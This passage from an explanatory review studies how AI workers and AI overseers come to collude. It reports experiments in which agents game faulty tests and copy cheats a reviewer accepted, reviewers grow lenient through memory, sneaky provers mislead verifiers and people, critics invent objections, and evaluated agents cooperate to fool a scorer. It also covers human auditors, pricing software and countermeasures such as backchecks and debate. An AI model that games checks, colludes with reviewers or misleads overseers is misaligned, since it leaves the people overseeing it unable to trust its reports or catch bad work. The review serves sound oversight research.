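Collusion may outlast its reward because models tend to repeat what they find in their memory. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that models learn much from the scores recorded there. When the researchers gave models earlier attempts at a task with the scores reversed, randomised or removed, the models improved almost as much as they did with true scores. In one coding experiment, 16% of a model's answers matched an earlier attempt when the model couldn't see those attempts. The figure was about 31% when the model saw them with their true scores, and about 27% when it saw them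 all marked as failures.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though, because Cahyono's agents started with a record full of rejections and moved away from it. Kwon and colleagues also left out written reflections and used bare scores rather than a message explaining which verdict was wrong.

A small test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs suggests that remembering the rewarded episodes in particular sustains collusion. After the reward stopped, agents that remembered everything colluded in 72% of the next ten episodes. Agents that remembered only their last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five and none of the next five. Their collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, even though they had accepted again after the reward stopped.

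The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit and planted faults in Bob's work for three episodes. Colluding agents could evidently still review, since they accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, about the same as agents with no memory. However, the planted faults may have been easier to spot than a partner's natural mistakes, because the untrained agents in *PROVE* accepted most wrong work even when the log could be sent.

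Some of these findings may overstate how persistent collusion is. Cahyono used only pairs that began colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that take longer to start might also stop sooner. The type of task also matters. When five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, announcing the end of the reward nearly ended collusion, and both agents accepted in only 1 of 25 episodes.

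### How one accepted cheat spreads

A lenient verdict affects one partner in these games, but in larger teams many workers may see which work passed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments on what workers do after seeing this, with 20,111 agents in total. Most of them used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and required agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could cheat by adding a special case that returned the wrong answer required by the faulty test. An automatic check accepted any program that passed the visible tests.

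When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The checker never changed, so the agents were gaming it rather than colluding with it. The results do show that a single false approval can lead many other agents to cheat if they can see it.

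Part of the effect comes from the approval itself. When Vaid kept the cheat the same but added a line saying that an audit had reversed its acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96% to 68%. With no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 in a similar group that had an empty record and wasn't told this.

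A recorded cheat also shows later agents a method that works, even if a reviewer rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next workers saw those cheats in the record, nearly all labeled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 workers cheated anyway. This fits Kwon's finding that marking an attempt as a failure does little to stop a model from repeating it. An accurate overseer may therefore not be enough if other agents can read the rejected work. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work would stop the spread, but has not yet done so.

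The habit sometimes carried over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, even though its record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's written notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Notes seem to pass on much less of the habit than the full record does, similar to what Cahyono found when deleting agents' notes.

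Warnings helped if they came early. In teams where the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, a warning in the team chat about the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating to 20%. The same warning left cheating at 82% after the system had accepted the cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings.

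Vaid planted the cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Every task was also a programming problem with a faulty test. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem, which suggests that spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

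## Observation of working systems: auditors, fuel stations and AI agents

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which work was wrong. In a working system, usually nobody knows this, so an overseer's false approvals look the same as its correct ones. The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a study of human overseers in which someone repeated the measurements.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

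Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The auditor visits three times a year, measures the pollution in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the factory and the state regulator. The factory corresponds to the worker, the auditor to the overseer, and the regulator to the designer.

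The system had formal safeguards. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Idowu and colleagues list staff rotation among the standard defences against overseers who grow too close to those they oversee. But a factory that has to change auditors still chooses the next one, so a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win business.

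Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the measurements at a typical textile factory, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, much like the supervisor in Bac and Kucuksenel's model who accepts money not to look.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was the 473 factories in two industrial regions that had to submit this kind of audit. For two years, 240 of them stayed under the old rules. The other 233, chosen at random, came under new rules with four changes:

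- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

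Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at factories under the old rules. The legal limit for airborne particles is 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of it. The backchecks found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that range. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. It seems that auditors often wrote down a number just under the limit without measuring, even for clean factories.

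The estimates for all pollutants together imply roughly the following shares of readings within the legal limits.

| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% |
| New rules | 67% | 62% |

Auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points under the old rules and by about 5 under the new ones, a fall of 81%. If they never reported a clean reading as dirty, their false approval rate fell from about 65% to 14%.

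A gap between audits and backchecks can have causes other than collusion. Factories knew the audit dates in advance and could have cleaned up for the day without the auditor's help. But factories under the new rules could do the same, and had more reason to. Shared error is also unlikely, because auditors and backcheckers used the same technology and procedures. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and their readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new rules. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and their reports depended on who was paying and checking them.

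The factories also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules than at the others. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The average was 191 and the limit was 30, so a factory could cut its pollution a good deal and still break the law, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

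### Which of the four changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They had too few factories to test each change separately, and some changes probably wouldn't work alone. For example, an auditor who fears a backcheck but still needs to be rehired has a reason to stay lenient. Without backchecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep making up numbers.

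There is some weaker evidence about the individual parts of the new rules. Reported pollution at factories under these rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Nothing similar happened under the old rules. However, the researchers had also shown each auditor how the pay formula worked by applying it to the first year's readings, and seeing those scores may have had its own effect. Backchecks may also have had a separate effect, since auditors reported more accurately at factories under the old rules after one of their clients had recently been backchecked. Higher pay alone is an unlikely cause, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more honestly only at factories under the new rules, even though they had the extra income when auditing either group.

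The pay for accuracy looks too small to satisfy the condition for a collusion-proof contract. The most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten, and a factory at risk of that could presumably have offered its auditor more than 17,500 rupees. False reports still fell sharply. Perhaps factories found it hard to arrange secret payments with auditors they hadn't chosen, or auditors feared losing their licences.

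The package resembles rewarding an AI overseer without giving any weight to approval. The flat fee pays nothing extra for a favourable report, and the accuracy bonus depends only on the readings that someone checks. The experiment is good evidence that such a change can make real overseers much more truthful, but weaker evidence about learning. The auditors presumably knew what they were doing. The old market also favoured firms that were already lenient, whereas joint training has to produce leniency by changing a model's weights.

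### Fuel stations in Germany

Programs that learn while they interact are harder to observe in real markets because firms rarely disclose what software they use. German fuel stations are easier to observe than most firms because they must report every price change to a public authority in real time. According to trade publications, pricing software that learns from its own results became widely available to these stations in 2017.

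Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred from prices which stations had adopted the pricing software. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, explain the method in a summary of the accepted study, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team looked for abrupt changes in four behaviours: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to changes in the oil price and the local weather. For each behaviour, they found the week with the clearest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. Most breaks came in the summer of 2017, which is consistent with when the software became available.

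Stations that adopt the software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits. For example, a station with a new, ambitious manager might buy the software and raise its margins for unrelated reasons. The researchers therefore estimated the effect using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, which they took as a sign that headquarters was encouraging adoption. This works if headquarters' decisions are unrelated to conditions at a particular station, which is plausible but hard to prove.

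The method and some of the figures changed between versions. In a 2021 draft with the same title, Assad, Clark and colleagues used three behaviours, including the average size of price changes.

| | 2021 draft | Accepted version |
|---|---|---|
| Stations counted as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
| Average rise in margins after adoption | 9% | about 15% |
| Rise where every station adopted | 38%, in markets with two stations | almost 40%, in markets with two or three |

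A still earlier draft put the rise in two-station markets at 28%. In both the draft and the published study, margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in the smallest markets only if all stations had adopted. When only one of two stations adopted, average margins in the market didn't change. In the 2021 draft, both stations had adopted in only about 100 of nearly 1,300 two-station markets, so the largest estimate is based on a fairly small number of markets.

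The timing is the main reason to suspect that the programs learned to cooperate. In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted them. Stations in these markets also became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. That could be punishment, although Tran and Yu's benchmark seller also lowers its price after a rival's cut, without punishing anyone. The draft's data end in December 2018, so for most adopters they cover only a few months after the first year.

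### Other explanations for the higher margins

In the published study, margins didn't rise at stations without competitors. They should have risen there too if better demand forecasts, rather than cooperation, explained the higher margins elsewhere. Some adopters may also have been misidentified, since a station that reacts to a rival's new software might look as if it had adopted the software itself. The draft argues that this can't happen very often, because in each of 390 two-station markets only one station ever looked like an adopter.

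It is harder to rule out that two stations used the same company's software. The researchers can't see which program a station runs, and *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* mentions advertisements by at least one company that serves several German fuel brands. If one program sets both prices, or passes information between customers, margins could be high without two programs learning to cooperate. For this reason, Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software.

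Prices can also go up because several programs make similar mistakes, or because programs that react quickly compete less fiercely even without colluding. The 2021 draft cites theoretical work on both explanations and states that there is no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or fuel brands. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a literature review, rates an early draft of the study as only "weak positive" evidence.

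The sellers in Calvano's experiment also learned slowly, needing about 850,000 rounds, which would take nearly a century at one price an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tried a more modern learning method in the same simulated market. It reached high prices within about 50,000 rounds, and in 36% of simulations the threat of punishment made undercutting unprofitable. Frick estimates that 50,000 rounds would take about six years if a round lasts an hour. It could take longer in practice, because the stations in the 2021 draft changed their prices about nine times a day after the break in that behaviour. If each price change counts as a round, 50,000 rounds would take 15 years.

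So the stations' software probably didn't learn to collude from scratch through live trial and error. It may have needed less time because, as Clark and Ershov describe, such programs first train on past prices and sales. A supplier could also pool experience from many stations. Both explanations are guesses, because outsiders haven't inspected the software. The study is better evidence that margins rise when all competitors adopt such software than that the programs learned to collude on their own.

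### AI agents in use

There is no documented case of a deployed AI overseer that learned, through joint training, to approve bad work from its worker.

Some of the conditions for such collusion already exist. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report funded by the Australian government, that organisations already use AI agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code. Many also let coding agents review their own code, according to a survey reported by Kerner, but this is evidence that the coder and reviewer share weights or habits, not that they were trained together. A company that buys a finished model to use as a reviewer normally does not change its weights, although the reviewer may still become lenient through its memory, as Cahyono's agents did.

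Joint training happens earlier, at the developer. Researchers have published several methods for training a worker and a judge together, but these publications don't show whether a developer used one to train a particular product, or how that product's verdicts changed during training. A customer who buys both the worker and the reviewer from one developer may be unable to find out whether they were trained together.

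Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating cooperated to get a scorer to accept cheating. However, these agents were workers acting together, and the case did not involve an overseer trained alongside them.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the problem is rare. Auditors in Gujarat reported widespread compliance, and researchers needed backchecks to measure how much of it was false. To document a similar AI case, an investigator would need correct answers for a sample of the work, the overseer's verdicts on that sample and some knowledge of how both models were trained. Few outsiders have all of these. Reid and colleagues also point to gaps in the evidence on how groups of agents fail.

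A company that runs both models can order its own backchecks on a random share of the approved work. Warning signs that are easier to check may help it decide what else to backcheck. Audits in Gujarat were priced too low to cover the measurements, and an AI review is similarly suspicious if it uses less computation than reading the code would take. Another sign would be scores that cluster just above the pass mark, as the auditors' readings did just below the legal limit. Neither sign is conclusive. Factories might have been aiming for the limit and just meeting it, and Duflo and colleagues could reject that explanation only because they had the backchecks.

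Backchecks on AI reviewers may also go out of date quickly. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost, which makes it unclear when a changed agent counts as a new one. A reviewer's clean record from last month may be a poor guide to this month's version, so a company would have to repeat the checks after each update. If the reviewer belongs to another organisation, the company may not even learn about an update.

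## Theory and experiments that give the models opposed rewards

If a shared reward can teach an overseer to approve bad work, a designer might try giving the overseer and the worker opposed rewards. Reversing the overseer's reward isn't enough, because an overseer rewarded for every rejection learns to reject everything. Researchers have instead rewarded the overseer for judging correctly while the worker tries to persuade it, or added a critic whose reward rises when the worker's falls.

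### A prover that persuades and a verifier that checks

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, put a prover in the worker's role and a verifier in the overseer's. The prover argues that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes", and its reward rises with the probability the verifier gives to "yes", whether or not that is the right answer. The verifier's reward rises with the probability it gives to the right answer. Their rewards are therefore aligned when the right answer is "yes" and opposed when it is "no".

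In one of their tasks, a picture made of 10 × 10 coloured squares contains a small plus sign, and the verifier must decide whether the plus is a particular colour, say blue. The prover sees the whole picture. The verifier can look at only part of it, but the prover can tell it where to look. After training, the prover sends the location of the blue plus if there is one. If there isn't, it sends the location of whatever looks most like one, and the verifier looks there and answers "no".

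A good checking procedure is both complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim, and sound if no prover can ever convince it of a false one. A verifier can be complete without being sound by approving everything, or the reverse by rejecting everything. Soundness is much stronger than a low false approval rate with one prover, because it has to hold against the prover that is best at fooling the verifier.

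To test for soundness, Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier, then either kept training the prover against it or searched directly for the messages most likely to produce a "yes". The verifier still accepted almost no false claims, though the result for the picture task is the best of four training runs. They also trained a pair in which both models earned a reward when the verifier was right. When they froze that verifier and trained a prover to mislead it, the verifier accepted every false claim.

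That second pair shared a reward for the truth rather than for approval, so the verifier had no incentive to be lenient. But its partner never tried to mislead it, so the verifier presumably learned to rely on the messages instead of checking them. A shared reward based on ground truth can therefore produce an overseer with no defence against a worker that has a different objective.

### Why the verifier has to commit first

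Suppose half of all claims are true and the verifier can't judge them without help. If the verifier ignores the prover's messages, it is right half the time. The prover then gains nothing by sending the right location, so it may as well send noise, and while it sends noise, the verifier gains nothing by reading the messages. This outcome is useless to the designer, but it is a Nash equilibrium, as stable as the pair in the earlier example that settled on bare answers and skimming.

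The outcome is different if the verifier commits to a rule and the prover then adapts to it. The verifier can choose the rule "answer 'yes' only if there is a blue plus at the location in the message". The prover's best response is to send the location of a blue plus whenever there is one. The verifier is now always right, so ignoring the messages is no longer its best choice.

The general proof has the same structure. It assumes that the verifier has at least one complete and sound rule available. If the verifier picks such a rule, it makes no errors when the prover gives its best response. Any other rule either rejects some true claim whatever the prover sends, or accepts some false claim when it comes with the right message, which the prover will find. The verifier then makes errors it could have avoided, so when it commits first, every equilibrium is complete and sound.

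If the prover commits first instead, it does better by sending noise than by sending honest messages, a strategy that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". The prover's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". With honest messages, the verifier might give "yes" a probability of 99% for true claims and 1% for false ones, so the prover's average penalty is about 2.3. With pure noise, the verifier can do no better than give 50% each time, and the penalty is about 0.7.

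The verifier must also commit to a rule before it sees the question. Otherwise, when the correct answer is "yes", it could adopt the rule "answer 'yes'" and never learn to check anything.

This guarantee assumes that a reliable checking rule exists, that the prover always finds its best response and that training reaches the equilibrium. In their experiments, Anil and colleagues let the two models learn together, because making the verifier commit first takes a lot of computation. Learning together leaves the useless equilibrium possible, so they took steps to avoid it. In one task, they updated the verifier five times for each update of the prover. In the picture task, they first taught the prover to recognise the right answer, so that its early messages would be useful to the verifier. The verifier's reward also requires known answers during training, which many designers don't have.

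### Helpful and sneaky provers

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on language models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, using school mathematics problems with known answers. One model played the prover in two roles. It earned the most when the verifier gave a high score to a correct solution in the helpful role or a wrong solution in the sneaky role.

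In each round, the researchers first trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from the provers of earlier rounds. They then froze it and trained the prover against it in both roles. At the start of the next round, they reset both models to their original weights and kept only the collected solutions. This procedure approximates a game in which the verifier commits first, and it gives the two models little chance to build up a private understanding.

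The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with three kinds of separately trained sneaky provers. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size, measured by training computation. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size stayed vulnerable to two of the three attacks until the last of five rounds. The verifiers also got better at picking a correct solution from a set in which half were wrong.

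Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, also became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds, but their accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell. The figures on sneaky solutions come from a pilot study with design flaws, but they suggest that the method also produces a model that is better at misleading people. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct. A prover trained only to give correct answers solved even more problems, but its solutions became very hard to follow.

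The sneaky role may not be the only reason the verifier became harder to fool. In another version, the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only for the verifier's score, the reward that produces one-sided gaming. The researchers still retrained the verifier each round on labelled examples of the prover's output, and in most cases it again became harder to fool. This suggests that much of the protection comes from the known answers, as with the gold examples that Dash and colleagues used. However, this version didn't make solutions noticeably easier for people to judge.

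The verifier's size also mattered, since a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, but they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the result.

### Verifiers that ask questions

In both experiments, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) relaxes some of the restrictions that Anil and colleagues place on the two models' strategies, and proves that equilibrium and reliable checking then need not coincide. It changes the game in three ways.

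- The verifier can question the prover over several rounds.
- The rewards depend on the verifier's worst case and not on its average.
- In one version, there are two provers, which can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate while the verifier questions them.

A verifier can have an excellent average and still have a serious weakness. If one program in a thousand fools it, a worker that finds this program can get it approved every time. Separate provers make it harder to keep a false story consistent. In the leap-year example, the verifier could ask one prover how many days the function counts from 28 February to 1 March 2100, and ask the other whether 2100 has a 29 February. If the answers are "two" and "no", the program is wrong.

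Hammond and Adam-Day tested several such games on a programming task. For each problem, they took two human-written solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into one, with a median change of seven characters. GPT-4o models acted as provers, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini acted as verifier. Every game produced better accuracy than training the verifier alone, and the two that allowed questions did best, raising accuracy by around 11%.

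The comparison probably makes the games look better than they should against the lone verifier. The researchers trained only on cases the verifier had judged correctly, and the lone verifier, which already accepted too little, came to accept even less. When they replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose a great deal. In every game, the same change also made it less common for the verifier to fail all ten attempts on a program.

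### A critic that gains when the worker loses

Without known answers, the designer can't reward a verifier for being right, so debate training adds a critic instead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. A worker writes a solution, a critic argues that it is wrong, and a judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes favour the worker, the worker's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

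One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both the worker and the critic. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with frozen weights. The researchers used the known answers only to measure results, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

| Source of the worker's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

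The critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using known answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the gain's persistence more important than its size. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. The worker had learned to add text imitating the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained such text by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This is useful because a designer without known answers can't see when to stop training.

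The judge's votes always give the two debaters rewards that add up to 1, though either can also lose reward for writing too much or breaking the required format. One debater's gain from the votes is the other's loss, so no verdict benefits both. In an experiment that came close to testing whether this prevents collusion, the researchers used a weakened judge and told the worker to give wrong answers. They told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, which includes defending wrong solutions. Critics with this instruction often accepted flawed mathematics at first. By the end of training, they were inventing errors instead, and the worker was solving the problems again, with about the same peak accuracy as without the instructions. Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test, because models may hold on to a learned habit more firmly than to an instruction.

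Opposed rewards stopped the critic from covering for the worker but didn't make the critic honest. It learned to object to nearly everything, even when told to confirm correct solutions. It won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, so the researchers capped them at 50 to 150 words. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the worker's solution. Giving the worker a turn to reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which workers became more accurate, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

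The experiment shows that debate can reduce one-sided gaming, but because the judge was frozen, it doesn't test whether a judge trained alongside the debaters would collude with one of them. The earlier example of an overseer with a weight on approval suggests that it could. At a weight of 0.25, a good critic can still push a bad solution below the judge's threshold. At 0.5, no objection changes the verdict, so giving the debaters opposed rewards wouldn't help.

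### Would varied systems collude anyway?

All these designs use two or three models in fixed roles. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2025) argues more broadly that designers can get trustworthy answers from many AI systems that they don't trust individually, even very capable ones. He is responding to a common worry that such systems would inevitably collude against people.

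Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier: few participants, similar histories and goals, free communication, repeated dealings in which each can see what the others did, and common knowledge of all this. Collusion is also easier if it can succeed when some participants refuse to join. Designers can reverse each condition. They can have several different systems propose answers and others criticise them, restrict which systems can communicate, give each system only the information its task requires, and use fixed models that treat every problem as new. Drexler expects these measures to be practical because many of them improve the quality of answers anyway. He needs to show only that collusion fails under some arrangements, because the opposing view is that it would succeed under all of them.

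The case for using many reviewers depends heavily on their independence. If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of exposing a bad plan, and they decide independently, all five stay silent only about 17% of the time. If they are five copies that always decide alike, they all stay silent 70% of the time.

Critics of the argument doubt that real systems would be so independent. Large language models learn from much of the same text, which may partly explain why Zhou's three judges, all from different developers, accepted many of the same wrong answers. A designer can't withhold general knowledge of how other models behave as easily as the details of a task.

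Shared weights are a more serious problem, because copies give the same answer to the same input and should count as one source. Companies still have a reason to use copies, because they save memory. In the debate experiment, separate weights for the worker and the critic would have doubled the memory required.

Drexler's fixed models don't build a relationship, but many agents now keep a memory, and Cahyono's reviewers became lenient through their memory. Joint training also involves repeated contact. Even if the models treat each problem as new, thousands of earlier rounds have shaped their weights, and freezing the weights afterwards preserves whatever the models learned.

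A further objection is that systems much more capable than people may find a way to cooperate that the designer didn't foresee, even when their rewards seem opposed, if they can predict one another's decisions. The experiments so far can't settle this because the debaters' rewards were almost exactly opposed, while most pairs of systems with different goals would both gain from some bargain.

Drexler's conditions mostly address systems that might plan a deception together. An overseer rewarded for approving can collude without planning to, so separate goals are the condition that matters most for joint training. Adding more reviewers that are also rewarded for approving would achieve very little.

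### Rewarding the first to report

Competition authorities break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel to the European Commission. They propose a similar scheme for AI agents, in which the first agent to report collusion, with logs as evidence, would escape the penalty, and those that reported later would benefit less.

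Suppose two agents each get a reward of 10 by colluding. The designer gives 12 to the first agent that reports the collusion and −10 to the other. Each agent then does better by reporting, whatever its partner does. If its partner stays silent, the agent gets 12 by reporting and 10 by staying silent. If its partner reports, the agent gets −10 by staying silent and an average of 1 by reporting, since it has an even chance of reporting first.

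However, Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might take turns colluding and reporting to collect the reward. With these numbers, the pair earns 12 − 10 = 2 each time, so this would benefit them if honest behaviour earned nothing extra. The designer can prevent this by making the penalty at least as large as the reward. Agents might also make false reports, so the evidence has to be something the designer can check.

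Idowu and colleagues cite results from models for two of the measures they discuss. Chica and colleagues penalised Q-learning sellers for charging more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. Keppo and colleagues found that language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when they ran on different algorithms. The leniency scheme is still a proposal. Its most detailed version, by Banerjee, guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others then try to punish it. In theory, the guarantee leads to competitive prices without ever being paid out.

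Idowu and colleagues also suggest rotating agents and their overseers. But when the incentive stayed the same, rotation didn't prevent false audits in Gujarat, and replacing one agent usually didn't end collusion for long in Cahyono's experiments.

Offering leniency in return for a confession suits a worker and an overseer less well than it suits a cartel. An agent can confess to collusion only if it recognises what it did as collusion, and an overseer that training has made lax may not see that it has anything to confess. Rewarding the overseer for demonstrating a fault would serve the same purpose without requiring a confession. Agents may still answer a direct question truthfully, as Cahyono's colluding agents did when an auditor asked about the missing log. A designer may therefore learn more by asking a reviewer whether it ran the tests than by inviting it to report collusion.
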